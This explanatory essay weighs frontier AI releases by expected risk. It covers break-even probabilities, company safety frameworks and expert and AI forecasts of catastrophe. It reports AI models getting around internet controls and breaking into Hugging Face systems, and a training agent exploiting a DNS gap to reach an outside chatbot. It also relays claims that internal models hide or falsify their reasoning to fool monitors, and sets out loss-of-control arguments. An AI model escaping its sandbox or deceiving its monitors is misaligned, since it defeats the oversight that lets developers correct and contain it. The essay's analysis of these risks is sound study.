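# Judging the release of a frontier AI model by expected risk: how probabilities of catastrophe are estimated and what threshold could be acceptable

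## What does a company decide when it releases a flagship model, and what would expected-risk reasoning ask of it?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at least as capable as the best existing ones. Such models write text and computer code, help with scientific research and work through long tasks with little supervision. A few companies build them, including Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States. Each company's flagship model is the most capable one it offers or is about to offer. Before every launch, the company makes a release decision about whether to make the finished model available, when, and to whom.

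Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, count the release of a model among the "go/no-go decisions" of AI development, and point out that a company that goes ahead necessarily accepts some risk. In their example, launching a system might mean accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon by following the system's instructions. They also observed that companies did not appear to have clear limits on how likely and how severe a harm they would accept.

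Companies weigh the risks and benefits of a release in words. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the post that launched its flagship in June 2026, states, "Releasing a model this capable comes with risks". The post compares the danger of serious damage from cyberattacks with the good the model could do in defending software and developing medicines. Expected-risk reasoning would make this comparison with numbers, by weighing a release's expected harm against its expected benefit.

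### The stages of release, and which of them a company can undo

People start using a model well before its launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. External deployment can mean giving selected partners access, giving the public access through an interface, or publishing the model itself for anyone to download.

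Inside the company, staff run the model to test it and put it to work. Stopping is easy at this stage. OpenAI trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and can halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after employees trying it out saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. The company used those failures to design new tests. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that companies describe their safety tests as coming before deployment, yet nobody can test a model without first deploying it to the testers, and a model skilled at manipulation could already do harm at that stage.

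Selected partners often get access next. TechSpot reported that, starting in April 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of its Mythos model to about 150 organisations, which then found more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. The public got access to Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 and the partners' version, Mythos 5, are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards for partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still describes one model with two levels of access, one for all users and one for organisations that apply and pass a check.

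The public uses Fable through an interface that sends requests to data centres running the model for Anthropic. Users receive only the answers, so the company can filter what passes through. At launch, Fable's safeguards routed queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

The company can also disable a model entirely. On 12 June the US government, fearing that it had learned of a way around the safeguards, ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. To comply, the company disabled them for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Willison (2026), whose script was querying Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week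 government standoff* (2026), the government then let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and Fable was available again worldwide by 1 July.

A company cannot recall a model in this way once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines, share it, or retrain it to remove the safeguards. The company can take the file off its website, but it cannot withdraw the copies people already have.

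Even after a developer withdraws a hosted model, users keep what they have already learned from it. An attacker who used Fable on 10 June to find a hole in a bank's software would still have known about it on 13 June. Withdrawing a model protects people against harms that build up slowly or that somebody notices early, but does little against harms that require only one successful use.

### Two routes to catastrophe

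Misuse, the more familiar route, is when a person or group with bad intentions uses the model to do something they otherwise could not do, or could do only slowly and at great cost. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers large cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its central concern is that models could lower the barriers to such attacks. One level of ability OpenAI watches for is being able to help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon.

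The other is loss of control, which OpenAI uses to mean situations in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Häggström gives the usual argument for taking the extreme case seriously. A system far more capable than people might end up with goals its makers did not intend, and almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps itself running and gathers resources. He adds that such a system would not need robots to act in the physical world, since it could persuade people to act for it. He thinks it is much more debatable when such systems might arrive than whether they are possible.

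Keeping a model in-house removes much of the danger of misuse but less of the danger of losing control of it. The danger of misuse grows with the number of strangers who can use the model, which is why Anthropic vets the users of one version and filters the other. Loss of control, however, could begin with a model that only employees have ever used.

### Probability, expected harm and thresholds

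The probability that releasing an AI model will cause a catastrophe is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident someone is, given their evidence, that it will happen. Insurers can estimate the probability of a car crash by counting past crashes, but no past AI release has caused a catastrophe, and each new model differs from the last. Someone who puts the probability at 1% should be as confident of a catastrophe as of drawing the one red ball from an urn of a hundred. Two well-informed people may hold different probabilities for the same release without either having made an arithmetic error.

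Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that a release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an incident that kills 50 people and a one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic that kills ten million. The incident contributes 0.05 expected deaths and the epidemic 10. The epidemic makes up nearly all of the total even though it is much less likely, a pattern that recurs throughout the subject.

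Definitions of "catastrophe" vary. Here it means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or more. OpenAI's framework uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. The invented epidemic would be a catastrophe but not an existential one.

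Limits on AI models come in several kinds, which Koessler and colleagues separate by what each one measures:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act, above which a model gets closer scrutiny.
- A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer has to add safeguards.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself, for instance that the chance of criminals causing a given sum of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

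Computation is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. Risk is what people care about, and it is the hardest of the three to estimate. Only a risk threshold specifies what probability of catastrophe would be low enough.

### The break-even probability

The simplest version of expected-risk reasoning allows for just two outcomes. Let B be the net benefit of the release if all goes well, L the loss if a catastrophe follows, and p the probability of the catastrophe. Release then has a positive expected value when

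(1 − p)B > pL.

Multiplying out the left side gives B − pB > pL, and moving the terms in p to the right gives B > p(B + L). Dividing by B + L leaves p < B/(B + L). The break-even probability is therefore

p* = B/(B + L).

The acceptable probability p* is 1% if the loss L would be 99 times as large as the benefit B, and about one in a million if L would be about a million times as large. When L is much larger than B, p* is approximately B/L, so a tenfold increase in the loss cuts p* to about a tenth.

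Using the formula requires an estimate of p and values for B and L in a common unit, which means weighing faster software development and new medicines against deaths.

Both values also depend on the alternative, because B and L are differences from what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models "already deployed across the industry". This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to a baseline, and its baseline is a world in which rivals' models are already in use. Compared with a world without any such models, the same release would look more dangerous. A company can also wait, add safeguards, or stop at the partner stage instead of permanently withholding the model, and each option has its own B, L and p.

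Finally, someone needs the right to make this choice, because the gains and losses fall on different people. Bove puts Anthropic's valuation in its May 2026 funding round at $965 billion. A company that counted only its owners' money could lose no more than its own value, however many people died, so it would set a far higher threshold p* than a company that counted everyone's losses.

### The taxi and the bridge

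Häggström opens his essay with a case in which most of these quantities are clear. You are in a taxi with your two closest family members, and a bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Success would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so of course you decline.

The formula gives the same answer. Suppose that each of the four people has forty years left to live, and that a minute saved in traffic is worth as much as a minute of life. Forty years contain about 4.2 million five-minute periods, so p* is about one in 4.2 million, and the driver's offer is about 42,000 times too risky.

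Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which in August 2025 was about to release GPT-5. Häggström grants that no activity is free of risk. He would not object if GPT-5 had a 10⁻³⁰ probability of ending civilisation, since crossing a street is probably more likely than that to set off a chain of events that ends in global disaster. The highest acceptable probability must be greater than that, and he tries one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

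The figure refers to the release of one model. Later in the essay, Häggström puts the current risk of human extinction from AI well into double-digit percentages, but that estimate covers AI development as a whole, so the two numbers do not conflict.

The figure of 8,000 expected deaths covers only the pL side of the comparison, so it cannot settle whether the release was justified. If each person has forty years left to live, as in the taxi example, a one-in-a-million chance of universal death shortens each person's expected life by about 21 minutes. This is the same loss in another unit, but it sounds much less alarming. Whether GPT-5 was worth 21 minutes to the average person depends on the benefit, B. Häggström declines to say how large B would have to be, partly because he doubts that anyone should simply multiply very small probabilities by very large losses.

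Häggström names three ways the release differs from the taxi ride, and thinks each obliges Altman to show more restraint than the driver. One is that the taxi passenger knows the probability, while no reliable estimate exists for a new AI model. He finds a precedent in the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Some of its physicists had wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and judged it very unlikely, though their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The project still went ahead with the first test in July 1945. This kind of ignorance does favour caution. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in ten million should act on the average, about one in two thousand, almost all of which comes from the higher figure.

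The stakes are also much greater, with eight billion lives instead of four, but within the formula that alone does not justify more restraint, because p* depends on the ratio of B to L, whatever their size. If a release gave everyone on Earth the equivalent of five extra minutes, its break-even probability would equal the taxi's. Häggström himself concedes that GPT-5 might do far more good than that. If it gave everyone an hour, p* would be twelve times as high, about one in 350,000. Greater stakes call for more restraint only if the death of everyone is worse than eight billion separate deaths, for example because it also rules out all future generations. Many philosophers believe it is. Häggström has some sympathy with them but prefers to rest his case on people alive now.

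Häggström's remaining point is that the driver asks the passengers before risking their lives, whereas Altman has asked very few of the eight billion people concerned, or perhaps none. The formula does not include permission, so p* would be the same if the driver had jumped the bridge without asking.

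## How do the leading companies decide whether to release a model today?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a document explaining how they handle their models' most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but it still used the old thresholds to classify the flagship model it released in September.

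All three documents are based on capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one may not proceed until the required safeguards are in place. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared many such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features it lists include commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. None of the three companies names a probability of catastrophe above which it would refuse to release a model.

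### Testing for dangerous abilities

Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. It has set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for manipulating people, and for speeding up AI research. In April it added lower "Tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. A model reaches one of these lower levels when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" its undermining human control.

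The company runs the tests before it first releases a new model to outside users. Testers give the model extra tools and computing power, because a determined outsider would do the same. An alert threshold is set slightly below each critical level, and a model that crosses it might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The company fully reassesses later versions of the same model only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. It can also skip the full assessment when it gives a model to a few trusted testers.

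OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it doubles the pace of overall AI progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would take one year.

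Showing that a model has an ability is easier than showing that it lacks one, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have treated an unresolved test much as they would have treated a failed one. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and took judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the danger of sabotage by the model, although its rules did not yet require one. OpenAI had the same difficulty with a model called Astra in August. It told the news site Axios that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, and it slowed the model's development before it had a firm answer (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

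### The safeguards that a threshold triggers

A model that crosses a threshold can still be released, but Google DeepMind asks for two kinds of protection. It uses security measures to keep thieves from copying the weights, and deployment measures to keep customers from misusing the model. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and checking who its users are. The company uses a security scale adapted from RAND, an American research institute. Google DeepMind's level "2+" is RAND's level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

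| Ability that defines the critical level | Recommended security | Google DeepMind's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with low to medium resources to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | 2+ | Some of these weapons are hard to defend against, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
| Gives substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but defenders can automate and adapt, so more security would probably cost too much innovation |
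| Systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm builds slowly and society can defend itself |
| Has accelerated AI progress well beyond its historical rate | 3 | A thief could use the model to build stronger ones, though the weights are worth less without the systems around them |
| Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 | A thief could soon reach far more powerful systems, possibly with catastrophic results |

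The reasons in the last column are cost-benefit arguments without figures. Google DeepMind weighs the benefit of stronger security against the loss of innovation, and for cyberattacks it favors innovation. Its rules also let it accept weaker security if "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Of all the passages in the three companies' rules, this one is closest to the break-even comparison.

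Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model by judging whether safeguards have brought the increase in the likelihood of harm down to "an acceptable level". Its reviewers may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will get the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other companies' models already make possible. The framework describes the required safeguards as proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation", and says the assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

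Under OpenAI's shorter rule, the company does not deploy a model at the High level until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the Critical level, it must also guard against the model's risks during development, even if it plans no release. The rule does not mention benefits, but OpenAI does in its public argument, writing of Astra that strong cyber models should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

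OpenAI's November account of its three stages, *Managing frontier AI risk*, adds a safety review between each stage and the next. Reviewers assess the model and its safeguards together, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), and the safeguards that matter most change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust its training to make a model behave, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before allowing that, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the model would behave. It also tests whether a monitor could catch the model misbehaving, which is easier if the model writes out its intention to cheat while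 reasoning. A public release requires further tests, and for the most capable models some of these come from outside organisations. Staff also review the alarms that the model set off during internal use.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required safeguards before release and could also require the company to pause development. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explain that the policy matched levels of ability with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause development if it could not provide them.

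Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals for its safety work and regular reports on the risk from its models. The new version has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on what the company commits to do in relation to competitors. It no longer obliges Anthropic to pause. After readers asked for clarification, the company added in April that it remains free to pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate".

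The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying explicitly that the old policy was a commitment outsiders should hold the company to. Others disputed how binding it had ever been.

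Expected-risk reasoning does not clearly favour either version of Anthropic's policy. A fixed duty to pause could block a release whose benefits were far greater than its expected harm, while a company free to choose can weigh the two. But under the fixed duty, outsiders could check whether Anthropic should have paused by comparing the model's abilities with the list of required safeguards. Under the new policy they have to judge the company's reasoning, so they rely much more on what it publishes.

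### Risk reports and safety cases

A risk report is a company's written account of how its models could cause severe harm, what it has done to prevent that, and how much danger it thinks remains. Anthropic says its reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", and it issues updates between reports when an individual model changes the assessment. The policy also has rules on what the company may redact and on review by outsiders. Although the reports are meant to quantify risk, Anthropic used a single word, low, to sum up the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their makers did not intend) as of July 2026. METR reviewed that claim in October.

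Google DeepMind's reports each cover a single model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for instance, applies the company's framework to its flagship model of November 2025. With each of its most advanced models, OpenAI publishes a "system card" containing results from tests of ability and safety.

A safety case must argue from the evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use, rather than only report results. To show that a model will not help anyone make a biological weapon, a company might argue that the filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, that monitoring catches most people who try repeatedly, and that whatever gets through is too little for a novice to work with. A reader can challenge each step, for example by finding a wording that gets past the filters.

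When a model has reached a critical level, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which it defines as "an assessable argument" that safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The definition does not specify what level is acceptable, so a well-argued safety case can still support a release that most people would consider too dangerous.

OpenAI's post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documents during training, before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI still describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear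 plants, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

### Who signs off

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for its revenue, make the final choice to accept or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees their decisions.

Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. The governance section of its Frontier Safety Framework is one paragraph long. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter frontierrisk, called that section thin and found that the company still relied on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

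Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body set up to keep the company to its public mission. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. These powers do not include a veto over a launch.

OpenAI has recently let outside assessors in as well. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, interviews with employees and the timing of publication. The assessors can tell OpenAI, and later the public, that a safeguard is weak, but OpenAI still decides whether to release the model.

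### The decisions of 2026

In the year's first notable release decision, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations in April, about two months before releasing a filtered version to the public. The delay let defenders repair their software before the ability to find flaws became widely available.

In July, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. 日本時事新聞 reports that a research model OpenAI had no plans to release carried out most of the intrusion. A review held just before launch would not have examined that model. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and afterwards tightened its rules for training and testing as well as for release.

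When OpenAI warned about Astra on 7 August, it also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest model it intended to release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

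By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that this called for stronger safeguards before release. Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the most capable it had made broadly available, with much stronger protection against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and warned other users that the safeguards might sometimes block legitimate work.

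OpenAI released the model broadly 27 days after the first public warning. In that time the company became more certain that the model was dangerous, but it went ahead because it had also become more confident in the safeguards. It therefore accepted the risk that the safeguards would fail, and it did not publish an estimate of how likely such a failure was.

The next pause came within three weeks. On 20 September, an AI agent being trained on a task that involved searching for information found a gap in the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before it stopped. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while staff investigated and added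 two independent barriers.

During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also delayed a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in finishing its tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The statement shows that OpenAI had a minimum standard that a model could fail, but not how high that standard was.

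### Doubts among employees

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described models far more powerful than those on sale, which had proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

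Readers cannot tell from a group of sources that size what share of the staff agrees with them, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The sources' technical claims are harder to dismiss. They told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. OpenAI's reviews depend partly on reading that reasoning. If the sources are right, an unsafe model could pass the tests because it is good at passing them, and the reviewers would then underestimate the probability of catastrophe most for the models where it is highest.

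An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson also rejected the proposal to keep the strongest models for internal use, saying that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit first. Neither company gave a level of risk at which it would refuse to release a model.

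### The risk limit that the words imply

A company that releases a model acts as if the probability of catastrophe, p, were below the break-even value B/(B + L), whether or not anyone has calculated that limit. If the company says the model's benefits are worth as much as saving 1,000 lives, and the catastrophe it fears would kill a million people, the break-even probability is about one in a thousand. If it releases the model while believing that the risk is one in 500, it either values the benefits about twice as much as it admits or gives less weight to the deaths.

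Comparing a company's release decisions could in principle narrow down the highest probability of catastrophe it would tolerate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and, 25 days later, held back GPT-6.1 Astra. If the two models had equal potential benefits and losses, OpenAI's limit would lie between its probability estimates for the two. But OpenAI has published neither estimate, and it may have worried more about frequent small harms from the second model than about rare enormous ones.

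The frameworks contain most elements of expected-risk reasoning. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels for weapons and cyberattacks by the "additional expected harm" a model would cause, compared with a world without generative AI. The three companies consider likelihood and severity, and sometimes benefit, but they combine them differently from the formula, and some of the differences could change a decision.

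A capability threshold creates a sudden step, although expected harm rises gradually. Google DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the company's capability levels, however little good it would do. A model just above the threshold needs safeguards and a special review. The formula has no such step, and it could reject a nearly useless model below the threshold and approve a very valuable one well above it.

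Expected harm is also a sum over every route to disaster, while the frameworks mostly examine one route at a time. Google DeepMind describes only the safeguards needed to make the risk acceptable "relative just to the specific" level a model has reached. If reviewers tolerated a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe from each of four separate dangers, a model could pass all four reviews and carry a total risk of about one in 2,500.

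OpenAI's requirement that risks be "sufficiently minimized" also does not account for benefits. Read literally, it applies the same limit to a model that would speed up cancer research as to one that writes slightly better emails. That makes it closer to a risk threshold than to a cost-benefit test, but it does not include the number that a risk threshold needs.

The companies describe risk in words rather than numbers partly because they do not know how to measure it. Anthropic had trouble even with a quantity far easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe. Its first policy called for tests that left a safety margin for a sixfold increase in a model's scale, but in 2024 the company admitted that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead, while noting that quantitative predictions might become necessary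 later.

Words like "low" and "acceptable" still leave room for enormous disagreement. Two reviewers can sign the same report even if one means a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe and the other means 1 in 1,000,000. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the first reviewer has accepted 10,000 expected deaths and the second has accepted one.

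## How are probabilities of an AI catastrophe produced?

The probabilities of catastrophe cited in public debate come from interviews, surveys and models of particular dangers, and nearly all of them concern AI as a whole. Each is based on somebody's judgement, even when a long calculation follows.

### Estimates by company leaders

The simplest method is to ask someone for their best guess at the probability that AI leads to disaster, which people in the field call their p(doom). According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

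The best-known figure comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. At a conference in Washington in September 2025, an interviewer asked for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. He did not define that outcome or say over what period it might happen. He assigned the other 75% to things going "really, really well", with nothing in between, so the split was probably a rough one. Two years earlier, in Fortune (2023), he had put the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%".

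Amodei's 25% figure has become more specific in the retelling. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a post by a nonprofit that studies predictions about major risks, reports it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. In the quoted remark, Amodei mentioned neither extinction nor decades. He also didn't mention a particular model, so the 25% is not an estimate of the risk of releasing Claude Fable 5.

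In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Other people's estimates vary widely. Elon Musk has said about 20%, and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, says 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

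A leader's estimate can draw on things outsiders never see, such as tests of unreleased models, but outsiders can't tell from the number how the leader reached it. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same September, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Two people who agree with him could still have very different p(doom)s if one expects somebody to build such a system within five years and the other doubts that anybody will.

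### Expert panels

Everyone on a panel answers the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth round, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The respondents were AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

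"Expert" is a broad term here. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports on a round held in August and September 2025 with 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Fewer than a quarter of the experts (63) were computer scientists. The others were 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 60 economists and 57 people from industry.

LEAP defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. At today's population, that would be more than 800 million deaths, far more than COVID-19 caused. The median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe on this scale at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

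The same experts gave much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. Most forecasters expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The disasters that count toward the 62% but not the 2% range from a train crash to an epidemic that kills hundreds of millions. A company deciding on a release would need to know how the probability falls as the severity rises.

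Another panel shows how much the wording matters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025 in a three-round Delphi study, a format that lets participants revise their answers after seeing the group's. They judged that if business continued as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. That is over thirty times LEAP's figure for all AI risks together. But this panel's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute elsewhere treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion. At that rate, $100 billion corresponds to about 45,000 deaths, so a purely financial disaster could qualify with a small fraction of the harm required of a deadly one.

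LEAP also asked for forecasts under different scenarios of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert thought a catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how severe a disaster would become, since some expected accidents to lead to protective rules long before a tenth of humanity had died.

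A median does not reflect how high or low the most extreme answers are. If five experts said 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 30%, the median would be 2% and the mean 7.6%. If all five deserve equal trust, expected harm depends on the mean, so a panel's reported median can be too low for estimating expected harm even when every member has answered well.

Survey participants also don't have to argue with one another. The Institute had tried having forecasters debate in 2022, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Rose Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion.

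### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four models, at most one per family, that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability. The first four were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Every week, each model searches the web, chooses and reads its sources, and submits probabilities with a short rationale. AIRO then reports the median of their forecasts.

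Its definition of a catastrophe is close to LEAP's, which is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table compares AIRO's forecasts of 10 September with the median LEAP expert's from May and June. All of these forecasts cover every AI system in the world.

| AI-related catastrophe by | LEAP, if AI progress is slow | LEAP, no assumption about progress | LEAP, if AI progress is rapid | AIRO |
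|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12.3% |

For 2050 and 2100, AIRO's figures are higher than the experts' figures for a world of rapid progress. However, the estimates from its individual models varied. For 2050, Opus 5's estimate was 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%. The median was 6%, so the other two estimates must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, well above Opus 5's.

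AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on the pace of progress. The median forecast for the best model's score on the capabilities index on 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model's forecast instead assumed a score that the model had given a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, the forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. A high score would be a sign that every company was moving faster than expected, so the increase can't be attributed to the release of one unusually strong model alone.

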